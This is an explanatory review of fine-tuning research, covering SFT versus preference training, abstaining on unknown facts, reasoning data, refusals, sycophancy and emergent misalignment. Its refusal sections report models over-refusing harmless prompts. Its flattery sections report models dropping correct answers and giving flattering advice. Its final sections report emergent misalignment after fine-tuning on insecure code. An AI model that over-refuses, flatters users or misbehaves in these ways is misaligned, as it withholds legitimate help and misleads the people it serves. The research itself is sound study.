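Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know", which changed half of the training set. Their published accuracies count only the questions the model attempted, but the results for all test questions can be calculated from them.

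| Training answers for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real answers | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

The second model's share of correct answers fell by about 7 points, while its share of wrong answers fell by about 35. Further training no longer reduced its accuracy on the questions it attempted. Goldberg's claim that models need reinforcement learning therefore looks too strong, at least for short factual questions, because plain SFT can teach a model to answer "I don't know" if the demonstrations reflect which questions it can already answer.

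Matching the training data to what the model already knows takes the most work. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model answers to sort their questions, and the sorting would have to be redone for another model. Longer responses are harder to sort because one paragraph can mix facts the model knows with facts it doesn't. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Llama 3's developers took a related precaution by keeping their instruction data consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining.

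Whether a reward teaches the same lesson depends on how it treats mistakes. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$. A model whose answer has a chance $p$ of being right earns $p - c(1-p)$ on average by answering. That is more than zero only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses 1 point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the threshold is 75%. But a simple correctness reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Because wrong answers carry no penalty, reinforcement learning on this reward teaches the model to guess, even with a 5% chance of being right, instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

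How much training on human preferences penalizes a mistake depends on whether raters notice it and prefer a plain admission of ignorance. Telling raters to reward humility doesn't guarantee this, because they may reward answers that only sound humble, as InstructGPT's hedging about the cannonball suggests.

### Skills that keep improving

If fine-tuning only selects a format, a model's scores should rise over the first few hundred examples and then level off. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, measured how scores grew with the number of examples and fitted curves of this form:

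$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

Here $P$ is the score, $D$ is the number of examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each model and task. On such a curve, every tenfold increase in data multiplies the score by $10^{1/b}$. The published values of $b$ give these increases.

| Task | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 52% | 59% | 35% |
| Questions that need several steps | 28% | 35% | 34% |
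| Programming | 38% | 14% | 10% |
| Following instructions (Conifer data) | 26% | 28% | 21% |
| Following instructions (Dolly data) | 17% | 16% | 12% |

For Llama 3 8B, the curve gives a mathematics score of about 36 after 100 examples and 48 after 1,000. That is a large gain for a model that supposedly needs only a format. (The curve can't hold forever, since it would pass 100 at about 280,000 examples.)

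The table only partly supports a division between skills that need data and styles that don't. Programming improved slowly in Llama 3 and much faster in Llama 2, which started from a far lower score. Llama 3's pretraining had probably already covered more of what the test required. Model size also affects how much data is needed. On the fitted curves, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 needs about 2,500 mathematics examples to match the 70-billion-parameter version's score after 100.

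A rising score still doesn't prove that the model is learning new mathematics, because it may be getting better at using what it already knows. Gekhman and colleagues found clearer evidence of this second effect in their experiments with facts. They tested PaLM 2-S on questions that the base model had answered correctly with some prompts and incorrectly with others. After fine-tuning only on facts that the base model always got right, it answered 60.1% of these questions correctly. When it was fine-tuned instead on other facts that the base model got right only with some prompts, it answered 69.9% correctly. None of the test answers was in the training data, so fine-tuning had improved the model's access to knowledge it already had, not just changed its style.

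### Changing only the output layer

Chen and colleagues tried to separate style from deeper knowledge inside the network. A language model's final layer, the output layer, converts the results of the earlier layers into a score for every possible next token. The researchers trained only the output layer of a base model to match the predictions of the developer's tuned version. They defined superficial knowledge as whatever this training could reproduce.

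| Test and model | Base | New output layer only | Fully tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Llama 2 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| School mathematics, Llama 2 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| Truthfulness, Llama 2 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Truthfulness, Llama 2 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |

The new output layer recovered more than half of the gain in mathematics and most of the gain in truthfulness. It also beat fine-tuning on LIMA's data, which brought the 7-billion-parameter model to only 5.8% in mathematics and 42% in truthfulness. Chen and colleagues define the rest of the gain as deeper.

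One of their worked examples, the bakery problem, shows how a stylistic change in the opening of an answer can lead a model to the right method. The correct total is $694. The base model added the three prices per dozen, ignored how many dozen the customer had bought and answered $203. With the new output layer, the model opened with "To find the total cost", worked out each type of pastry separately and got all three subtotals right, but added them up to $894.

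### Counting adaptation in bits

Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that there is no reason to limit "superficial" to the output layer. That layer is also large. In Llama 2 7B, it has about 131 million adjustable numbers, or roughly 2 billion bits at the usual 16 bits each. They instead measure superficiality by the length of the program that adapts the base model.

That length includes a Python script and any examples, prompt or new weights the script uses. It excludes the base model, standard software libraries and the work of finding the program, so a prompt that took a week of trial and error counts the same as one written in a minute.

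The researchers compress examples and prompts using the base model. A token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes up $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes up one bit and a token with probability 1/1,000 takes up about ten. Text that the model predicts well therefore adds little to the compressed length.

By this measure, a program of 4,358 bits, about as long as 545 characters of ordinary text, was enough to bring the base version of OLMo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without help, the three base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. Much of the program is the script. The scripts for methods that put examples in a prompt take 3,704 bits by themselves, so if the program used such a method, its compressed prompt took only 654 bits.

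Such a small addition can't contain the rules of arithmetic. Presumably it gets the model to show its working and put the answer where the scoring program reads it. So the low starting scores may have understated what the base models could do.

Further gains required much longer programs. A program of 151 kilobytes, nearly 300 times as long, brought OLMo3-32B only to 78.4%, and longer ones hardly improved on that. The smaller SmolLM3 reached at most 58.4% on GSM8K with any program added to its base version, but 82.8% after its developers' full fine-tuning, which used about 150 gigabytes of data, including questions based on GSM8K's training set. The models needed programs of more than a megabyte to reach their best scores at following precise instructions, such as writing only in lower case, even though this seems much more a matter of format than mathematics does.

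These results fit Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx's curves better than the two groups' disagreement suggests. In both, a little information brings a large first gain, and further gains need increasing amounts. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see this as support for the hypothesis because they ask how much a short program can achieve, while Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx see it as a problem because they ask whether a short program is enough.

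### Reasoning from a few hundred solutions

Two projects from 2025 applied LIMA's approach to competition mathematics. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 800 worked solutions, and in *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues used 1,000. Both started from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and reported large gains. But Qwen's developers had already trained that model on a great deal of mathematics, so the solutions may mainly have prompted it to work at length and check itself.

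Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, tested how the results of fine-tuning depend on the base model. They fine-tuned four sizes of Qwen3 on the same 20,480 mathematics problems, using solutions from a larger Qwen model that included its long exploratory working. The 14-billion-parameter model improved at mathematics, programming and science. The 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse on every test. Its answers copied the length of the solutions and stayed long even late in training, while the larger models' answers became shorter as their accuracy rose.

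They also trained models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The solutions contain almost no mathematics beyond basic arithmetic, but they show one approach being tried and abandoned for another. Training on this game alone raised Qwen3-14B's score on AIME24, a set of problems from a school mathematics competition, from 14.7% to 41.7%. InternLM2.5-20B, which is larger but weaker at mathematics, went from 1.7% to 2.3%. The habit of searching and checking helped only a model with enough mathematical knowledge to use it.

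A small dataset also works better if the model trains on it repeatedly. With the same number of training steps, eight passes through 2,500 solutions brought Qwen3-14B to 61.7% on AIME24, while one pass through all 20,480 brought it to 48.0%. Eight passes through the full set, in larger batches, brought it to 66.0%. So an eighth of the data produced most of the gain, which supports the idea behind *LIMO* and *s1* for strong base models.

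### Does SFT only memorise?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could cope when the rules of a task changed. One task was a card game in which the model combines four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as ten in training, but as eleven, twelve and thirteen in the test. Another task was finding a route through city streets, and the test changed how the model had to give directions. Models trained with SFT learned the original rules but did badly under the new ones, while models trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the correct outcome, adapted much better. The reinforcement learning models had all been through SFT first, which the researchers found necessary to make the output format stable enough for reinforcement learning to work.

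The paper's title became a slogan, and Ren and colleagues set out to show that whether it holds depends on the conditions. After one pass through their mathematics data, the results fit the slogan. Mathematics scores rose a lot, scores in other subjects rose little, and some fell. When they trained for longer, scores in programming, science and instruction following typically dipped, then recovered and ended above the base model's, so a researcher who stopped early would have seen only the dip.

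Their comparison of datasets shows how much the demonstrations matter. All figures are for Qwen3-14B. The first three datasets use the same mathematics problems, and the last column gives a reward model's scores for answers to open-ended requests.

| Training data | AIME24 | Programming | Science | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 0.53 |
| Model's solutions with long working | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 1.42 |
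| The same solutions without the long working | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 2.11 |
| Existing solutions written by people | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | −0.45 |
| Countdown games with long working | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 1.36 |

The human solutions came from an existing collection that other researchers often use to study SFT. Many are short or skip steps, and training on them made the model worse in every column. Researchers who used only these data would have blamed SFT for a decline caused by poor demonstrations.

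Ren and colleagues also trained the same base model by reinforcement learning on the same problems, for the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. The comparison was uneven, because the SFT model was trained on a larger model's full working while the reinforcement learning model received only a reward for each attempt, and the two runs used different amounts of computing. It does show that reinforcement learning isn't always better. The results also don't refute Chu and colleagues' experiment, which used other tasks and no long working.

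Part of reinforcement learning's usual advantage over SFT may come from skipping some examples. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, studied models that handle both images and text. Their reinforcement-learning algorithm has the model answer each question eight times and rewards answers that are better than the group's average. If all eight are wrong, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from that question, whereas SFT still trains on it.

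The researchers tested this by running SFT only on questions that a model had failed all eight times. Its accuracy rose by 7 points on ordinary photographs but fell by 14 points on drawings and other artistic versions of the same objects. Training on questions that it sometimes got right raised accuracy by the same amount on photographs and by 1 point on the artistic images. Once the researchers removed the hardest questions from the training data, models trained with SFT did better on unfamiliar images than those trained with reinforcement learning.

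Those questions resemble Gekhman and colleagues' unknown facts, since the model had never produced the right answer to either before training. To avoid this kind of damage, a developer can test the base model first and leave questions it can't answer correctly out of the training data, which requires no human comparisons.

In nearly all of these experiments, a program could check the answer. The reward for making 24 from four cards is exact, unlike a reward model's score, so the dispute over memorisation has little direct bearing on training on human preferences. Ren and colleagues' last column is the closest these experiments come to a preference test, and it reverses the order of the two best datasets. The model trained on long working solved almost four times as many competition problems as the one trained on the short versions, but the reward model scored the second model's answers to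 everyday requests higher.

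## Tests of respect, refusal and flattery

To test how models treat people, researchers have asked raters to score replies, run them through software that detects offensive language, and counted refusals. Models fine-tuned on a small set of examples often do surprisingly well on these tests. Preference fine-tuning improves results less than might be expected from its lead in votes on helpfulness.

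### Eighty answers with chosen values

The year before InstructGPT, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) at OpenAI tried to change how GPT-3 talked about sensitive subjects. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, they first wrote down a position on each of eight subjects. On human characteristics, for instance, their position was that the model should treat beauty and likeability as subjective and oppose unhealthy standards.

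A professional writer then helped them produce just 80 demonstrations, with answers of 40 to 340 words. Seventy of the questions were on broad topics, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. The other ten covered subjects GPT-3 had handled badly. One was "Why does my boss yell?" The answer gives several possible reasons, including anger, a noisy room and joy, and suggests taking a breath and asking for a private talk. Much of this advice could also apply to the neighbour and his music.

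The researchers fine-tuned eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on these answers. They also fine-tuned control models on 100 passages of similar length from books and Wikipedia, which were well written but expressed no chosen values. Each model answered 40 sensitive questions three times. Three raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written position, without knowing which model had written it. Perspective, an automated service, estimated how likely a reader was to find each answer toxic.

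Raters gave the tuned models higher scores at every size, and the scores rose as the models got larger. Toxicity also fell most at the largest sizes, and the control models fell between the untuned and tuned ones. Tuning on well-written text alone therefore helped a little, but tuning on text that reflected the chosen values helped more. The table shows the raters' average scores for the 175-billion-parameter model.

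| Subject | GPT-3 | GPT-3 tuned on 80 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Physical and mental health | 3.20 | 4.56 |
| Political opinion | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 |
| Abuse, violence and threats | 2.86 | 3.93 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 |

An answer that scores near 4 can still contain bad mistakes. One test question came from a child whose teacher was abusing them. The tuned model recognised the abuse and suggested telling the police or another adult, but it also said the child should be "very grateful" for having a choice. Solaiman and Dennison picked that answer because its rating was close to the average for its subject.

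Only 6 of the 40 test questions resembled anything in the training set, so the model had learned something more general than ten answers. The researchers suspect that it was drawing on similar text from its pretraining, an idea close to the superficial alignment hypothesis that LIMA later proposed. On 18 tests of arithmetic, vocabulary and general knowledge, no score fell by much more than two points after the tuning.

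The raters, however, were scoring agreement with positions that the two researchers had written themselves, so a high score means that the model adopted those positions, which isn't quite the same as being polite. When the researchers collected the words that models most distinctively used about religious groups, two of the smaller tuned models still linked Muslims with terrorism. Solaiman and Dennison also point out that the same method could in theory teach a model nearly any position, including a bad one.

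### A few hundred refusals

Sometimes declining a request is the respectful response, and LIMA's training set included 13 examples of this. Zhou and colleagues then tested the model on 30 potentially sensitive prompts. It responded safely to 80% of them overall, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, compared with 18 of the other 20. LIMA refused outright to give a celebrity's address, but it was more likely to help when a prompt only implied a harmful purpose.

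Thirteen refusals were evidently too few, and Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested larger numbers in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA tuned on Alpaca's data without any safety examples gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. The researchers added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary ones. Adding as few as 100 made responses less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000 made them much less harmful, with no clear loss on general benchmarks. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a rough rule based on this work: if about 5% of the examples are refusals, the model will often respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

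These refusals took little human work because GPT-3.5 wrote them and the researchers only had to check them. But OpenAI had already trained that model on human preferences. The Berkeley copies of ChatGPT also benefited from OpenAI's preference training. Their output became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's conversations, because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did.

Learned refusals are also fragile. Bianchi and colleagues found that a model trained to decline harmful questions did so less reliably when similar requests were phrased as instructions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning for another purpose can weaken refusals too.

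Adding more refusals makes the model too cautious. When trained with 2,000 safety examples, it overreacted to more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" It had partly learned to react to alarming words.

### Giving reasons

A typical safety example starts with a stock apology and then explains why the request is a bad idea. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) separated the two parts. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, varying only the responses to the harmful requests. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless ones that contain risky-sounding words.

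| What the safety examples contained | Harmful requests the model followed | Harmless requests it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal only | 3% and 2% | 48% and 44% |
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 2% and 2% | 39% and 41% |
| Reasons only | 2% and 6% | 71% and 60% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 4% and 5% | 80% and 72% |

After training with apologies, the model wouldn't explain how to blow up a balloon, but after training with reasons alone it did, and it still declined to help blow up a house. Kim and Kim think a fixed phrase encourages the model to rely on surface cues, whereas a reason such as "counterfeiting money is illegal" depends on what the user wants to do. Even moving the apology from the beginning of the response to the end raised the share answered in one set of harmless requests from 39% to 60%. The model also followed slightly more of the harmful requests,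 but the improvement outweighs this for most purposes.

*SafeCoT* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models that handle images as well as text. On one unfamiliar test, a model trained on bare refusals rejected every input, including harmless ones, while models trained on examples with reasoning kept a better balance. *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024) disputes that refusal examples are the cause. Its training method uses a different loss and needs only 100 toxic prompts, yet over-refusal grew in much the same way as the model became safer. The two findings could both be right if any strong push towards safety can make a model overcautious and stock apologies can make the problem worse.

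Examples can also include the principle behind a reason. PALMS used written positions to guide the writer, but trained the model only on questions and finished answers. *STAR-S* (2026) has the model reason about a request using written safety rules and then respond. A separate moderation model keeps the samples that refuse a harmful request or help with a harmless one. The researchers fine-tune the original base model on the reasoning and the response, use the fine-tuned model to write new samples, and repeat.

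This is filtered SFT with a safety classifier in place of a mathematics checker. People have to write the rules but don't have to compare responses, and the classifier judges whether each response is right. If it mistakes a harmless question about medicines for a harmful one, the training data will include that mistake and a plausible argument for it.

### What comparisons did for respect

OpenAI tested InstructGPT for toxicity by giving it sentence openings that tend to draw offensive continuations from language models. When the prompt asked for a safe and respectful output, InstructGPT produced less toxic text than GPT-3. Without that request, the two models' outputs were about equally toxic. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

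So preference fine-tuning had mainly made the model better at following instructions, as one would expect when raters put helpfulness to the user first. OpenAI's least toxic model was the one trained only on demonstrations. But raters liked its continuations least, and OpenAI's researchers suspected that it was writing very short or broken text, so its low toxicity is not clear evidence that training on demonstrations works better.

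InstructGPT was about as biased as GPT-3 in tests that compare the probabilities a model assigns to two versions of a sentence, which differ in, for example, the gender of the person. An unbiased model would assign them equal probabilities. Asking InstructGPT to be respectful made it more biased on this measure. The researchers found no clear pattern in the direction of the bias. The tuned models seemed more certain of their choices, whether or not these followed a stereotype.

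Anthropic also collected separate comparisons for harmlessness. This aim conflicted sharply with helpfulness. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful response, and one trained only on harmlessness did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful one. Training on both kinds of data largely solved this, especially in larger models. Giving harmlessness ten times the weight cut accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

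The language models were harder to balance. Early versions gave the same exaggerated reply to anything even slightly sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

Anthropic's researchers blamed the way they had collected the data. Crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and then marked the *more* harmful of two responses. The model could learn from these choices what to avoid, but the data contained few examples of a good way to decline. "I can't answer that" was enough for a high score. The researchers had wanted the model to explain what was wrong with the request and perhaps talk the user out of it, which they called hostage negotiation. They partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training.

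Comparisons can therefore make a model too cautious as easily as demonstrations can. Demonstrations have an advantage here because a writer can supply a tactful refusal.

Anthropic's training made the model write more positively about every racial and religious group in the test. The researchers couldn't tell whether the differences between groups had changed, and the trained model's gender biases were very similar to the base model's.

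### Where flattery comes from

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear, or gives up a correct answer because they object. For example, if the user with the noisy neighbour adds that she plans to play her own music even louder, a sycophantic model might call this a great idea.

Human preferences are the most obvious possible cause of flattery, since people like others to agree with them. The best-known evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues (2023). *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that they tested five assistants for responses that match users' views, defer to users on facts or repeat users' mistakes. They also found that people and reward models often prefer a well-written flattering response. Training with a weak KL penalty can magnify even a modest preference of this kind.

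But that shows only that preferences could cause flattery. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training to find out when flattery appears. One test counts how often a model drops a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question as objections become more elaborate. Another counts how often it agrees with the user's stated opinion, where 50% would be neutral. The last measures flattering advice, such as comforting a user whom Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong.

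| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference fine-tuning | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Shares the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
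| Gives flattering advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference fine-tuning raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the flattering advice was already present after SFT. The largest late increase, in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions, came from a final stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

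Preference data may still be partly responsible for the flattery. In all three preference datasets, the chosen responses were on average more flattering than the rejected ones, as measured by the models' internal activity. But the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, and the four most flattering datasets for each model were all SFT data. Stronger models had written much of that SFT data, though, and had themselves been through preference fine-tuning. The flattery may therefore have started with human raters and reached the open models through that data, just as ChatGPT's politeness reached models trained to imitate it.

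### Giving way to the user

The share of answers that change under pressure is a crude measure, because a model may keep its answer either by discounting the user's claim or by having been very sure to begin with. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate the two. They use multiple-choice questions and define a model's lead as

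$$\text{lead} = \log p(\text{its own answer}) - \log p(\text{the suggested answer})$$

The push is how much that lead shrinks when the user says "I think the answer is B". The model can switch to B only if the push is at least as large as the original lead.

For example, a model that gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the user's answer 10% has a lead of $\ln 8$, or about 2.1. A model that gives them 50% and 25% has a lead of $\ln 2$, or about 0.7. A push of 1 changes the second model's answer but not the first's, even though both models give the user's opinion the same weight.

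Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models. Every base model shifted towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger who is usually wrong. Further training mostly preserved this ranking of sources, but made the lead of a model's preferred answer over the alternatives two to twenty times larger. The tuned models therefore changed their answers less often in this test, although they were no harder to influence.

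The pattern was different in conversations where the user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", and gave no argument or alternative. The three base models that the researchers could test mostly kept their answers. Every tuned model abandoned its answers more often than its base model did at the same level of certainty. The released models typically abandoned more than half of the answers they gave with low certainty, and between 6% and 52% of those they gave with the highest certainty.

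Here too, no single stage was responsible. Tülu 3 yielded to users most after SFT, and DPO then made it firmer, while OLMo 2 yielded more after every stage. Qwen2.5 was much better than the others at keeping a firmly held answer when the user proposed a different one, so fine-tuning doesn't inevitably cause this weakness.

These results seem to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that base models drop correct answers most of the time, but that study used objections that escalate to include justifications and citations. A base model that keeps its answer after a bare "Are you sure?" may still change it after a detailed argument, and it would be odd to call every such change flattery.

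To reduce flattery, some researchers subtract a penalty for it from the reward, according to Yao and colleagues, while others fine-tune on artificial examples of a model keeping its position. Yang and colleagues identified a direction associated with flattery in the internal activity of three models, then shifted the activity the opposite way while each model answered 20 questions based on mistaken beliefs. OLMo 3's flattery score fell from 27 to 16 out of 100. The other two models' scores fell by five or six points, which could be chance with so few questions. Yang and colleagues would rather prevent flattery by choosing better data at every stage, starting with pretraining.

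### Longer and less varied answers

Preference fine-tuning tends to lengthen answers, as it did with OpenAI's Reddit summaries, but training on long examples, such as LIMA's how-to articles, can do the same. Loss of variety is more closely linked to preference fine-tuning, because raising the probability of answers most raters like lowers the probability of other answers. With a weak KL penalty, advice that only a minority of raters prefer, such as writing the neighbour a letter, can almost disappear.

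Anthropic's researchers note that language models tuned by reinforcement learning typically produce a much narrower range of text. This narrowing forced them to redesign their measure of gender bias, because their tuned models were less than a tenth as likely as the untuned ones to complete a sentence such as "The CEO was a" with a gendered word. It also threatened their supply of training data, since comparing two nearly identical responses yields little information. They partly solved this problem by showing raters several versions of the model at once.

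SFT can narrow a model's choices too. The growing leads that Yao and colleagues measured in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 began at the SFT stage and increased with DPO. But their multiple-choice questions each have one correct answer, so certainty is less of a problem there than when a user asks for ten story ideas.

### Narrow examples with broad effects

PALMS showed that a handful of good answers can improve a model's behavior on subjects they never mention. Bad examples can also worsen behavior on unrelated subjects. When Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on code with security holes, it began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

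*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in which Betley and colleagues presented nearly the same code as material for a security course, and the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. The content of the code therefore can't be the whole explanation. The model apparently learned less from the code itself than from what it implied about someone who would hand it over without a warning.

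*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* looks for that character inside the model. Four unrelated kinds of bad training data involved the same small set of directions in the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. When the researchers blocked those directions throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broad misbehaviour fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added the directions to the original model without fine-tuning it, the rate rose to as much as 45.4%. Together, these results are strong evidence that the directions cause the misbehaviour, and they fit the idea that a base model already contains many characters and fine-tuning selects among them.

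Other work supports parts of this account. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) most involved in the misbehaviour, and found the same three among the top five in every fine-tuned model it examined. However, a model may behave badly on some questions and normally on others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activity before the harmful fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would lead to bad behaviour.

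The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the measured rate shifts substantially when a different judge scores the same outputs, and that the usual tests don't separate bad intentions from a general loss of ability. According to the paper, it is still an open question why narrow data have such broad effects.

A developer who reads training examples one at a time may not learn what they teach together. Greater variety doesn't necessarily help either. In the persona experiments, the model's conduct got worse when researchers spread a fixed number of bad examples over more subjects.

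## Comparisons at equal budget and with cheaper raters

OpenAI's researchers added 64,832 paid comparisons to free Reddit summaries but left it to others to run a test at equal cost. Raghavendra and colleagues did so in *Balancing the Budget*, with more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs. Other researchers have tried to make comparisons cheaper by having a language model do the rating or by reading preferences from forum votes.

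### Dividing a fixed budget

Raghavendra and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed budget of training examples, from 100 to 20,000, between demonstrations and comparisons. At first they assumed that both kinds cost the same. For each budget they tried five splits, from all demonstrations to all comparisons, and trained the model with SFT on the demonstrations and then DPO on the comparisons. They mainly used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and repeated the tests on versions as small as 1 billion parameters. They trained a separate model for each of four tasks.

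| Task | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | The posters' own TL;DRs | Choices by OpenAI's raters | How often GPT-4o prefers the model's summary to the poster's |
| Helpful answers | The best-rated answer to each prompt in NVIDIA's HelpSteer data | The best-rated and worst-rated answers from the same data | How often GPT-4o prefers the model's answer to a reference answer |
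| Following precise instructions | Model-written answers from Tülu 3 | Model-made comparisons from Tülu 3 | Share of instructions obeyed |
| School mathematics | GPT-4o's correct solutions | GPT-4o's scores for another model's solutions | Share of problems solved |

With fewer than about 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With more, the best mixtures contained mostly comparisons, often three for every demonstration. On every task except following instructions, 5,000 examples (1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 comparisons) did about as well as 20,000 (15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons), so the extra demonstrations must have added very little.

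The results were similar with KTO, an alternative to DPO that needs only a good or bad mark on each response. In mathematics, however, even the best split was only modestly better than SFT alone.

Parts of the design favoured comparisons. On Reddit posts, the demonstrations were the same kind of summary that the model was later judged against, so a model that imitated them perfectly would win only about half the time. A test with summaries written carefully for the purpose is still missing. In the helpfulness data, the preferred answer in each comparison could have served as a demonstration, and the comparison also supplied a bad answer, so at equal prices the developer got more information from the comparison.

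### The cold-start problem

Spending the whole budget on comparisons worked badly, especially in mathematics. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. DPO was poor at teaching a step-by-step format that the base model rarely used, as the exact solution for preference fine-tuning predicts.

In one test problem, Gloria is choosing between a pair of boots and two pairs of heels. One pair of heels costs $33, the other costs twice as much, and together the heels cost $5 less than the boots, so the boots cost $104. The table shows how an 8-billion-parameter Llama answered after different kinds of training, and its average answer length across 50 problems.

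| Training | Answer to the boots problem | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200, with no working | 289 |
| 1,000 demonstrations | $94, in clear steps | 426 |
| 10,000 comparisons | None; it repeats one line five times | 568 |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 comparisons | $104, in clear steps | 446 |

The model trained only on demonstrations had learned the layout but subtracted the $5 instead of adding it. The model trained only on comparisons had learned to favor longer, numbered answers and rambled. This is only one problem, but the pattern held on the full test. Allocating less than 10% of the budget to SFT raised scores on mathematical problems by 15 to 20%.

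In another experiment, only 100 of the 10,000 examples were demonstrations. Small numbers of demonstrations made a sharp difference in mathematics, while the benefit for following instructions grew more gradually. On the more stylistic tasks, larger models eventually improved with comparisons alone, though the smallest models hardly improved on any task.

The problem may be partly specific to DPO on a fixed dataset. The mathematics comparisons used solutions from a model that had already trained on 1,000 demonstrations, so the base model had to learn from answers it would rarely have written. Raghavendra and colleagues note that DeepSeek has improved a base model's reasoning through reinforcement learning without SFT. That method trains the model on its own attempts.

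### When a demonstration costs more than a comparison

Assuming equal prices is a simplification. When Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o produce their mathematics data, a demonstration cost about twice as much as a comparison, and they repeated the analysis with five price ratios. The table shows how many demonstrations a developer could buy for the price of 10,000 comparisons, and how many with a quarter of that money, spending the rest on 7,500 comparisons.

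| Price of a demonstration, in comparisons | Whole budget | A quarter of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 1,250 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| 0.2 | 50,000 | 12,500 |

They tested the ratios with Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics and instruction following. At most prices, the best plan was to buy some demonstrations first and then spend more of the money on comparisons. Spending mainly on demonstrations made sense only when the budget was small or when a demonstration was much cheaper than a comparison, as in the last row.

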